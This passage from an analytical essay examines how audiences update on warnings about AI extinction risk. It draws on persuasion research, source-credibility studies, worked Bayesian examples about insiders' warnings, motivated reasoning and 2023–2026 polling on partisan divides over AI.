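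The four AI essays did about equally well, although they differed a lot in style and one was, by its writer's estimate, a fifth as long as the others. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that wording matters less than subject. The result is weak evidence about the general public, because Alexander's readers liked his writing and nearly all of them already knew the debate. A commenter wondered whether people had raised their answers partly out of politeness to Alexander.

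### Why an audience at Harvard moved further

The change was larger at Nate Soares' talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The median overstates the change because people chose among ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a few people moving from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range were enough to raise it by 20 points.

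The 15 people who knew a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but arguments are likely to have the most effect on people who haven't heard them.

The study has no control group, so we can't know how much the answers would have changed after an unrelated talk. The audience had also just spent an hour with a speaker who believed that AI would kill everyone, which may have made a low estimate feel impolite, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. Still, the gap between the shares of people who raised and lowered their estimates would shrink to the one in the AI Impacts survey only if about a fifth of the audience had raised theirs for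 reasons other than the talk.

In the first round of that survey, by contrast, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

| Group | Counterarguments | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 40 people | printed below the argument | 18% | 30% | 53% |
| AI Impacts, about 500 people | none | 20% | 65% | 15% |
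| Kestin and Soares, 89 people | raised by the host in conversation | 33% | 61% | 7% |

About the same proportion of people raised their estimate with and without counterarguments. But with counterarguments, many people who would otherwise have kept their estimate lowered it. A split of 21 to seven among those who changed their estimate would happen by chance only about once in 80 times, so the effect is probably real. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused all of it, because the researchers changed them between rounds instead of assigning them at random.

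The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too. In about 35 minutes of conversation after a 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin put objections to Soares that he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may better understand human values. Soares could answer each objection, while the AI Impacts readers saw objections that nobody answered. The two results can therefore both be right, because an unanswered objection lowers belief, while one the speaker answers may do little harm, or even help.

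Research on other subjects has had similar results. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only reasons for this view, and the other also mentioned reasons against it. The two-sided version worked better on soldiers who had disagreed at the start, and the one-sided version worked better on those who had already agreed. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many later experiments. He found that messages that raise and refute objections are, on average, somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that mention objections without refuting them are somewhat less persuasive.

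People persuaded by two-sided messages also seem more likely to stay persuaded. In a 1953 experiment, people who had heard both sides were much more likely than those who had heard only one to keep their new opinion after a later speaker argued against it. This may matter for the warnings of September 2026, because Jacob Coxon's thread was short and mostly one-sided, and anyone it convinced would have heard Jensen Huang or Donald Trump disagree within days.

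Other differences probably contributed to the gap. The Harvard audience was self-selected and started from a far higher median than the 11% in the AI Impacts survey. An hour of talk also contains many more reasons than a paragraph. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would help separate these causes. If estimates then rose, the missing replies would explain much of the difference, but if they still fell, the Harvard audience would explain more of it.

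The same reader called it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the effect, but the reversal can be reasonable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% out of vague dread has a reason to lower the figure after learning that even a good argument for the risk has serious objections. The result does mean that a survey showing people one argument by itself measures only how they would react in a one-sided debate.

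Opinions about AI policy may be more stable than estimates of extinction risk. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, paired most policies with the strongest objection to each and made respondents choose between the two. It also asked some questions in several wordings. Support for oversight held up across the versions, though the institute itself decided which objections were strongest.

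## Why the messenger matters

People who can't judge a claim often have to judge the speaker instead. Few readers of Jacob Coxon's thread could check whether AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, and it was much easier for them to form a view of Coxon.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

The division of source credibility into expertise and trustworthiness goes back to Carl Hovland and other Yale psychologists in the 1950s. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) turned these judgements into a questionnaire. In their study, 237 people read a blog post by a fictional scientist about a fictional drug for improving mental performance, then rated him on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. Pairs such as competent–incompetent and qualified–unqualified measured expertise. The questionnaire split trustworthiness into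 integrity (honest–dishonest, fair–unfair) and benevolence (moral–immoral, considerate–inconsiderate).

Readers who found the scientist honest also tended to find him competent. Ratings of integrity and expertise correlated at 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Perhaps a reputation for honesty leads people to overestimate a speaker's knowledge, or some people may simply think well of scientists in every respect.

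Larger surveys use similar scales. *Trust in scientists* surveys add openness to feedback as a fourth quality, and *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes twelve questions answered on scales such as "very inexpert" to "very expert" and "very dishonest" to "very honest". Scientists scored 3.62 out of 5 overall but 4.02 for competence, according to *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, so people doubt scientists' character more than their knowledge. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* discusses an earlier suggestion that scientists lose trust by seeming competent but cold. It distinguishes warmth from morality, since people can find a politician both friendly and immoral.

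Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on whether credibility changes minds, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students articles on four disputed subjects and varied only the name at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was credited for some students to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class trusted, and for others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted. Across the four subjects, the share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but distrust made them less willing to accept the conclusions.

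The subject seems to have mattered too. On submarines, Oppenheimer persuaded 36% of his readers and Pravda none, whereas on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. Each figure comes from only about 30 students, so chance could explain the contrast. But it would make sense if the source counted for more on submarines, which students couldn't judge for themselves, than on cinemas, which they visited. Extinction by AI is also hard for readers to judge for themselves.

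A month later, the students had often forgotten which source went with which article, and their scepticism about the articles from distrusted sources had faded. If the same happened after September 2026, the rumour that Coxon was a Democratic operative would have hurt his warning most in the first weeks. But the public kept hearing about Coxon, while the students heard nothing more about Pravda's article.

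### How Americans see the people who build AI

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They asked 13 questions on a five-point scale to a panel recruited to represent US adults, with about 1,500 to 1,700 people in each round. Higher scores in the table are always more favourable.

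| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. Their worst score, for unintended consequences, had hardly changed since 2024, although the number of people who had used AI had grown a lot.

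A low score of this kind doesn't necessarily make a warning less believable. Someone who thinks AI scientists cause unintended harm already accepts part of what Coxon and Evan Hubinger say. Such a person might distrust AI scientists who promise that their systems are safe but believe those who say they aren't. Respondents may also take "AI scientist" to mean a university professor or an OpenAI employee, and they may trust the two very differently.

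Political views made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 1.32 points higher for climate scientists and 0.85 points higher for scientists in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The data come from February 2025, 19 months before Donald Trump called the danger from AI a hoax.

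Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 45% had no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. This distrust is older than the September warnings. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The two polls' questions differ too much to show a trend, but Gallup (2026) asks the same question each year. It found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

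People say they prefer to hear from academics. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists scored well, while one in five people trusted nobody. Those who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. Among those who knew most, 26% trusted nobody, so knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people easier to reassure.

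An employee who resigns has an unusual advantage as a messenger. His years in the company make him look expert, and leaving it distances him from leaders whom three quarters of the public distrust. A professor whom the public trusts may lack inside access, and a chief executive who has that access may not be trusted.

### Experiments that change the speaker

Polls about trust ask people to predict how they would react to a speaker. An experiment can test how they actually react by attributing the same claim to different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI and the environment, or no text. Some texts said that AI saves energy, and others said that it uses as much as whole countries do. Each text was attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet.

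People's responses depended heavily on what the text said and hardly at all on who said it. On a scale from −100 to +100, good news raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 20 points, whether it came from a scientist or the news. Bad news lowered it by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The source made a detectable difference only to how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. The bad news also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points, although the text was about electricity.

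This evidence that the messenger doesn't matter is weaker than it looks, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists. Few people distrust an ordinary news outlet as much as Yale students distrusted Pravda. AI's environmental effects are also less contested than the risk of extinction from AI, so readers had less reason to consider the source.

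A speaker's perceived politics may matter more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which the speaker was ChatGPT. Short messages implying that it was biased against a participant's party made it noticeably less persuasive, though it still changed minds. The researchers had told the chatbot to be truthful, so participants seem to have discounted accurate information because of where they thought it came from. People might treat a human differently, but on this evidence calling Coxon a party operative would have reduced his persuasiveness among Republicans without eliminating it.

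*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) is a closer test. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. Zhang has released the data and the design but no findings. About 106 people saw each source, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two sources, but a smaller one could be missed. None of these experiments included a campaigner, so they can't show how the public would respond to the same warning from Nate Soares and from Dario Amodei.

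The Engagious dial tests come nearest to testing whether the messenger matters, since they replaced the chief executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and the account worked better. It also had a believable source. As The Straits Times notes, OpenAI itself revealed the attack, and companies rarely invent embarrassing stories about themselves.

Campaigners already act as if the messenger matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to talk about AI wiping out humankind. One instructor was Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer. The creators have little expertise in AI, but their followers already like them. The approach could backfire if followers come to see the videos as part of a campaign.

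### Why people believe a speaker who pays

People can say that AI might kill everyone without believing it, so saying it is evidence of belief only to the extent that people who don't believe it are less likely to say it. The evidence is stronger when speakers have to give something up, because that deters people who are pretending more than people who mean it. Coxon gave up his job and his unvested shares, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought the danger was imaginary.

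A speaker's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that it outweighs what the speaker gains. Coxon also gained an audience of millions, so resigning might have been a small sacrifice for someone who expected to make a career out of that audience. Amodei's call for a slowdown could cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue, but he asked the whole industry to slow down together, so his company needn't lose ground to its rivals. Jensen Huang sacrificed nothing by offering reassurances, since a man who sells chips would be expected to give them whether he believed them or not. They are therefore weak evidence about his sincerity and don't show whether he's wrong.

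The sceptical equivalent of Coxon would be a safety researcher who gave up a career built on extinction risk to say that the danger was exaggerated. Listeners should give that person the same credit.

The closest experimental evidence I can point to concerns a smaller sacrifice.

*No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public finds researchers more trustworthy when they criticise their own work and say they will do better. Participants read about a fictional Dr. Romberg and rated the researcher on adjective pairs like those of Hendriks and colleagues. Readers may trust self-criticism because it puts a researcher's reputation at risk, much as resigning puts a salary at risk, but they may also reward it simply because it is good scientific practice.

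Noticing that a speaker has something to gain can also make a listener think harder rather than dismiss the speaker. According to *Beware of vested interests*, this vigilance improves reasoning about scientific evidence, but only for some people.

### Sincere, but right?

Whether Coxon means what he says and whether what he says is true are separate questions, and a resignation answers the first much better than the second. The rule for updating a belief shows how much better. It uses odds, so that a 50% chance is 1 to 1 and a 10% chance is 1 to 9:

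odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Coxon is sincere. Suppose also that nine of every 1,000 people in Coxon's position who truly had this fear would resign over it in public, compared with one of every 1,000 who didn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1 and the listener becomes 90% confident that Coxon is sincere.

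The same listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI will kill everyone unless companies change course. An insider has a 60% chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, since rapid progress and anxious colleagues can frighten people either way. Out of 100 possible worlds, the danger is real in ten, and the insider believes in it in six of those. In the other 90, the danger isn't real, but the insider believes in it in 36. So an insider who believes in the danger is right in six worlds out of 42, or about 14% of the time.

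A listener who is completely certain that Coxon is sincere shifts by only four points, and one who is 90% confident shifts slightly less. The result depends on how closely insiders' fears follow the facts.

| Insider believes if the danger is real | Insider believes if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
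| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |

People who trust Coxon and people who don't may be disagreeing about which row applies. One reason to favour the lower rows is that insiders see models before release and know about failures that outsiders never hear of. A reason to favour the upper rows is that people who already feared AI were probably more likely to apply to a company like Anthropic, so they would be afraid whatever they found there. The first two rows seem more plausible for claims about extinction, because nobody, including insiders, has yet seen a superintelligent system. For a claim such as "our models sometimes break out of their tests", insiders would belong near the bottom of the table.

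### What Coxon was in a position to know

Marcus makes the same distinction without the arithmetic. He thinks Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified him to describe views that are common there, if not universal. Marcus calls Coxon's account of those views the most important part of the thread, and he is alarmed that staff keep building something they consider so dangerous. He also defends Coxon's expertise against somebody who had called him an entry-level employee. Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

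But Marcus sees less reason to think that employees of AI companies understand how the world works outside their technical field, which predicting extinction requires. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, a prediction of extinction would still have to explain how they could kill everyone. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated answer from the people who issue these warnings, and he adds that these people seem to know nothing about how war works.

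Coxon's job gave him special knowledge about some of the claims in his thread but not others. He could know that his colleagues were afraid and that executives spoke more mildly to the press than in private. His work on pretraining let him make an informed guess about how soon systems would become superhuman at hacking. But he had no special knowledge of pathogens, weapons or governments, which partly determine whether such systems would kill everyone, or of whether a global ban on improving models would work.

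Hardly anyone passes the rule, because no single profession covers machine learning, biology and war. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is no authority on war himself. The missing explanation also counts for less than he suggests. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. But that argument works only if AI would be as far ahead of people as the champion is of the beginner, and if it could use its advantage as freely in the real world as the champion can on the board.

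### When colleagues agree

After Coxon's post, Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed him, and Marcus notes that OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar. If each had reached his view independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. With the invented ratio of 1.5, two independent insiders would move the listener from 10% to 20%, and five to 46%, because the ratios multiply.

Colleagues' opinions aren't independent, though, because they study the same models, read the same internal reports and talk to each other. If the second insider adopted the first one's opinion, hearing from him adds nothing, and the listener stays at 14%. If he is equally likely to have adopted it or thought it through himself, the listener reaches 16%. If a hundred employees all became afraid because of the same report, the listener learns about as much from all of them as from one.

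Agreement among colleagues is much better evidence about what they believe, since each confirmation makes it less likely that Coxon invented or exaggerated the mood. Hubinger could also speak with more authority than Coxon about the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, because his department works on that problem.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different information and employers. Geoffrey Hinton, who backed Hubinger's estimate, had no stake in Anthropic, but he and the insiders have read much of the same literature. Michael Vermeer's group at RAND started from weapons and pathogens instead of AI models, so its doubts about extinction are more independent of the laboratories' fears than another AI researcher's endorsement would be.

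Agreement among sceptics also counts for less when their views aren't independent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* together, so their agreement counts as roughly one opinion, and a critic who quotes Emily Bender doesn't add a second opinion to hers. The outside evaluators Amodei promised to admit to Anthropic would see the same models as its staff but be more independent, since they would have a different employer and perhaps different habits of thought.

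## Motivated reasoning and party loyalty

Rules for how much a warning should change a listener's mind assume that the listener has no preferred answer, but many listeners do. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH. Belonging to a party teaches people nothing about AI, so the gap could mean that one or both sides believe what suits them. It could also arise if people in both parties reason well but differ about whom to trust. An ordinary poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

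### Reasoning towards a conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the modern theory of motivated reasoning in 1990. Sometimes people want an accurate answer, as when they choose a surgeon, and sometimes they want a particular answer, as when they read about the dangers of a habit they enjoy. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, but their preference affects which memories they search, which standards they apply and how soon they stop looking. If they can't build such a case, they give up the conclusion.

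In one experiment, men and women read an article saying that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who were in no danger, heavy and light coffee drinkers found it about equally convincing. So the women who drank a lot probably doubted the article because it threatened them, not because they knew more about caffeine.

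Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, applied motivated reasoning to public arguments about risk, calling his version cultural cognition. One voter's opinion about AI has practically no effect on whether AI kills anyone, but it may have a large effect on how the voter's friends and colleagues treat him. He can therefore be better off sharing the group's view even when it is false. Kahan expected risks to divide people in this way only once a position had become a sign of group membership, as it has with climate change in the United States. Donald Trump's posts of 14 September, which grouped the AI warnings with climate change, could have begun to turn positions on AI risk into such a sign.

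### What an experiment has to rule out

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from people on opposite sides judging the same material differently. Kahan and several colleagues gave Americans a small, easily misread table of invented results. Some were told the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others were told the same numbers showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the rash table correctly, but they did much worse on the gun table when the right answer went against their politics. The two sides therefore disagreed more among people who were good with numbers than among people who were not.

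Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out a weakness in designs like this one. Researchers can randomly assign people a table but not a party, and Democrats and Republicans held different beliefs about guns before the experiment. Someone who has good reason to think that a ban works will suspect a mistake when a table shows the reverse and will look again, whatever they would like to be true.

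To show that people believe something because they want it to be true, an experiment has to change what they want without changing what they know, including what they know about the source. Kunda's experiment came fairly close, because the article threatened only one sex. Political experiments rarely do this. Telling a Republican that Trump holds some view may make her want to agree, but it also gives her evidence, since she presumably thinks Trump is often right. James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed the research on climate change opinion in 2019 and concluded that most of it is consistent with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

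### Two listeners and one warning

A worked example shows how far apart such people can end up. Suppose that Ruth and Carl both put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and that somebody at an AI company then issues a warning. Ruth thinks such a person would speak up with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.2 if it weren't. Carl thinks the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. By the likelihood-ratio rule:

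- Ruth's odds become 3/7 × 0.8/0.2 = 12/7, or about 63%.
- Carl's odds become 3/7 × 0.4/0.6 = 2/7, or about 22%.

Ruth and Carl agreed before they heard the warning and are now 41 points apart, though neither wanted any particular answer. Carl's numbers make sense if he believes that a company with a truly dangerous product would keep quiet about it, while a company with a harmless one would gain by calling it frighteningly powerful. Jensen Huang hinted at something like this when he said that creating a problem is a good way to create demand. If a second, independent insider of the same kind spoke up, Ruth would reach 87% and Carl would fall to 16%.

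Kahan could reply that people's wishes also shape whom they trust. He and two colleagues described a fictional scientist to participants, including his impressive credentials and a passage from his book. Whether people called him an expert depended heavily on whether his conclusion suited their values. But an honest reasoner with no such motive would also put more trust in speakers who agree with them. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk from AI is real, Carl thinks there is a 30% chance, and both think a speaker is equally likely to be well informed or guessing. A well-informed speaker warns with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't, while one who is guessing warns half the time. After hearing the speaker warn, Ruth should put the chance that he is well informed at 55%, and Carl should put it at 43%. The differences in Kahan's study were larger than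 these 12 points. That may mean that motives contributed, or only that people held firmer opinions about the topics in his study than Ruth and Carl do about AI.

Carl's move in the opposite direction from Ruth's is probably unusual. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock brought together many experiments in which Americans read arguments or facts about policies. Supporters and opponents, Democrats and Republicans, tended to move toward the message by similar, mostly small amounts. If Carl gave the insider a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, he would rise to 39% while Ruth rose to 63%, which is closer to what Coppock found. But Coppock's texts mostly gave people reasons. A listener who hears only that colleagues are frightened has little to go on except the speaker, so differences in trust should matter more.

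The two accounts lead to different advice for anyone who wants Carl to take a warning seriously. If he distrusts people who sell AI, someone with nothing to sell might persuade him. If he needs the warning to be false because his friends say it is, a different speaker may not help much. In the Engagious dial tests, conservatives responded better to hearing about the Hugging Face attack than to executives' warnings. Distrust of the executives explains this more easily than a determination to reject the conclusion, but the tests took place before Trump told conservatives that the conclusion was a hoax.

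### Party cues in experiments

A *party cue* is a signal from a political leader about which position supporters should take. Cues generally have the most influence when an issue is complicated and when people know little about it or aren't much involved, according to research by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa summarised in *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration. Extinction risk from AI meets both conditions for most voters.

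Two well-designed experiments on subjects other than AI risk disagree about how party cues affect people's response to arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the earlier one, which Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus published in 2013. They paired strong or weak arguments for a policy with strong or weak arguments against it, and told participants that the parties were polarised on the issue, that they were not, or nothing about the parties. Participants favoured the side with the better argument when the parties seemed close. When the parties seemed far apart, participants followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they felt surer of their opinions.

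In 2023, Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand reported an experiment in which 4,531 Americans considered 24 policy issues. Some participants read a persuasive message, some learned that Trump or Joe Biden took the opposite view, and some got both. The leaders' positions shifted their supporters' views, often more than the messages did. But the messages worked about as well on people who had been told their leader disagreed as on people who hadn't. Participants seemed to treat their leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of information and add them up, which is roughly what the rival account predicts.

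If the later result applies to September 2026, Trump's posts would have lowered his supporters' concern without stopping them from listening to Jacob Coxon. Suppose that after a warning, two people both think there is a 63% chance that the danger is real, and then they hear Trump deny it. One is a supporter who thinks he would deny a real danger with probability 0.3 and an imaginary one with probability 0.9, so her estimate drops to 36%. The other thinks he would deny it either way and stays at 63%. The supporter's method is sound, but it would give her a bad estimate if she has misjudged how reliable Trump is on this subject.

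No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned a party leader's position on extinction risk. Research on AI and party affiliation mostly finds correlations. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed people in Germany and the United States about AI and content moderation. Supporters of the Greens and the Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want all four kinds of moderation in the survey. The researchers call this consistent with party cues, but people may equally have chosen the Greens because they already liked regulation. The same doubt applies to a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, described in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by what they thought AI would do to the economy.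 Those who saw a threat wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, optimists preferred retraining and education, and these beliefs tended to correlate with party.

### An experiment on why AI had not polarised

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing what happens when politicians take up AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they asked why parties in rich democracies had largely left the subject alone although most people expected AI to destroy jobs. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Only 24% of the control group knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, yet 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

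The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to read one of three statements, each three paragraphs long and written as if by a politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some of both kinds of policy.

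| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Mentions concern about job losses | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Uses pro-market arguments about AI | +8.3 points | +2.9 points | no effect reported |

The optimistic and pessimistic statements each shifted opinion in the expected direction and had more effect on people who disagreed with them, so opinions drew closer together. Someone reasoning to protect an existing view should resist a statement that contradicts it. A simpler explanation is that people learn more from an argument they haven't heard, and that a convinced pessimist has little room to become more pessimistic.

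People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were also slightly less willing to sign a Change.org petition, by about three percentage points from 45% in the control group. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Battiston and colleagues suggest that these results explain the politicians' silence, because parties look for issues that divide voters and mobilize their own supporters, and talking about AI did neither.

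The explanation fits 2024 better than 2026, when both parties were arguing about data centers and regulation before the midterm elections. The experiment couldn't have predicted the change because its statements weren't made by real people, and a statement becomes a party cue only when listeners know who made it. Participants had no reason to think their own party agreed with the statements. The statements were also about jobs, and a voter who has seen automation in the workplace has more experience to draw on when judging those claims than claims about extinction.

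*How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 American state legislators and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how party divisions over AI might start. Its proposed triggers include disagreement about what the problem is, which policy tools to use, and which interest groups take part. On this account, legislators can divide over AI without a president telling them to, because one party dislikes regulating companies.

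### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70% of 2020 Trump voters worried that AI could threaten humanity's future, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*. The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in 2021, when 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

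In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) put the figures at 50% and 51%. A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults that October also found hardly any difference. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and they call it "a relatively nonpartisan issue". By the time they published, however, the parties had diverged. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Pew conducted those interviews on 22–28 June, eleven weeks before Trump's posts.

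Most of this movement came from the most liberal and most conservative groups. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. In later YouGov figures on AI ending humanity, liberals' concern had risen to 17 points above conservatives'. Opinion split less suddenly than a comparison with Pew's 2025 figures, which showed the two parties about equally concerned, might suggest. The gap is wider in YouGov's figures partly because they leave out moderates, and the 19-point rise among YouGov's liberals is almost the same as the 18-point rise that Pew had already found among liberal Democrats by June.

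Conservatives are harder to describe. They became much less concerned about AI in daily life, but their concern about extinction fell by a single point. Polls from the spring of 2026 contain the same contrast. An NBC News poll found that 56% of Democrats and only 33% of Republicans viewed AI negatively, according to Newsmax. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, taken in the same week, 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, but the figure was 58% among Republicans, 61% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% among the very conservative. At that point Republicans liked AI more than Democrats did, yet they were more worried than the average voter about being ruled by it. (On YouGov's broader question from March, about "a technology" ending the human race, Democrats were the more worried, by 46% to 37%.)

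Democrats' growing pessimism about AI can be explained without party loyalty. The share of Democrats expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while Republicans stayed at about 70%. Axios suggests that the shift partly reflects fears for entry-level jobs, because young voters lean left. Trust in the companies also diverged. In the Harris Poll's reputation rankings, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. If trust rather than party loyalty shapes how people receive claims about AI, people who trust a company more should also believe more of its reassurances. But trust is a poor explanation of how people received the September warnings, because many came from Anthropic, whose reputation in the same rankings differed by only one point between the parties.

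Trust in government may have depended on which party was in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which used a separate question about confidence in the US government, reports that Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans by February 2026.

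### What Trump's posts can and can't explain

Trump called the danger a hoax on Monday 14 September. The polls before and after that date asked different questions, so each poll's date matters as much as its figures.

| Fieldwork | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (Pew Research Center) | more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| October 2025 (Eom and colleagues) | AI very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
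| 29 May–1 June 2026 (YouGov) | AI advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 22–28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center) | more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| finished by 15 September 2026 (YouGov) | concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| 13–15 September 2026 (Politico, via The Blaze) | at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
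| 18–21 September 2026 (YouGov) | risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 9–13 October 2026 (ABC/Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH) | high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

In most rows, "left" and "right" mean Democrats and Republicans. In the YouGov poll on AI ending humanity, they mean liberals and conservatives, and in Politico's poll they mean voters grouped by their choice for president in 2024.

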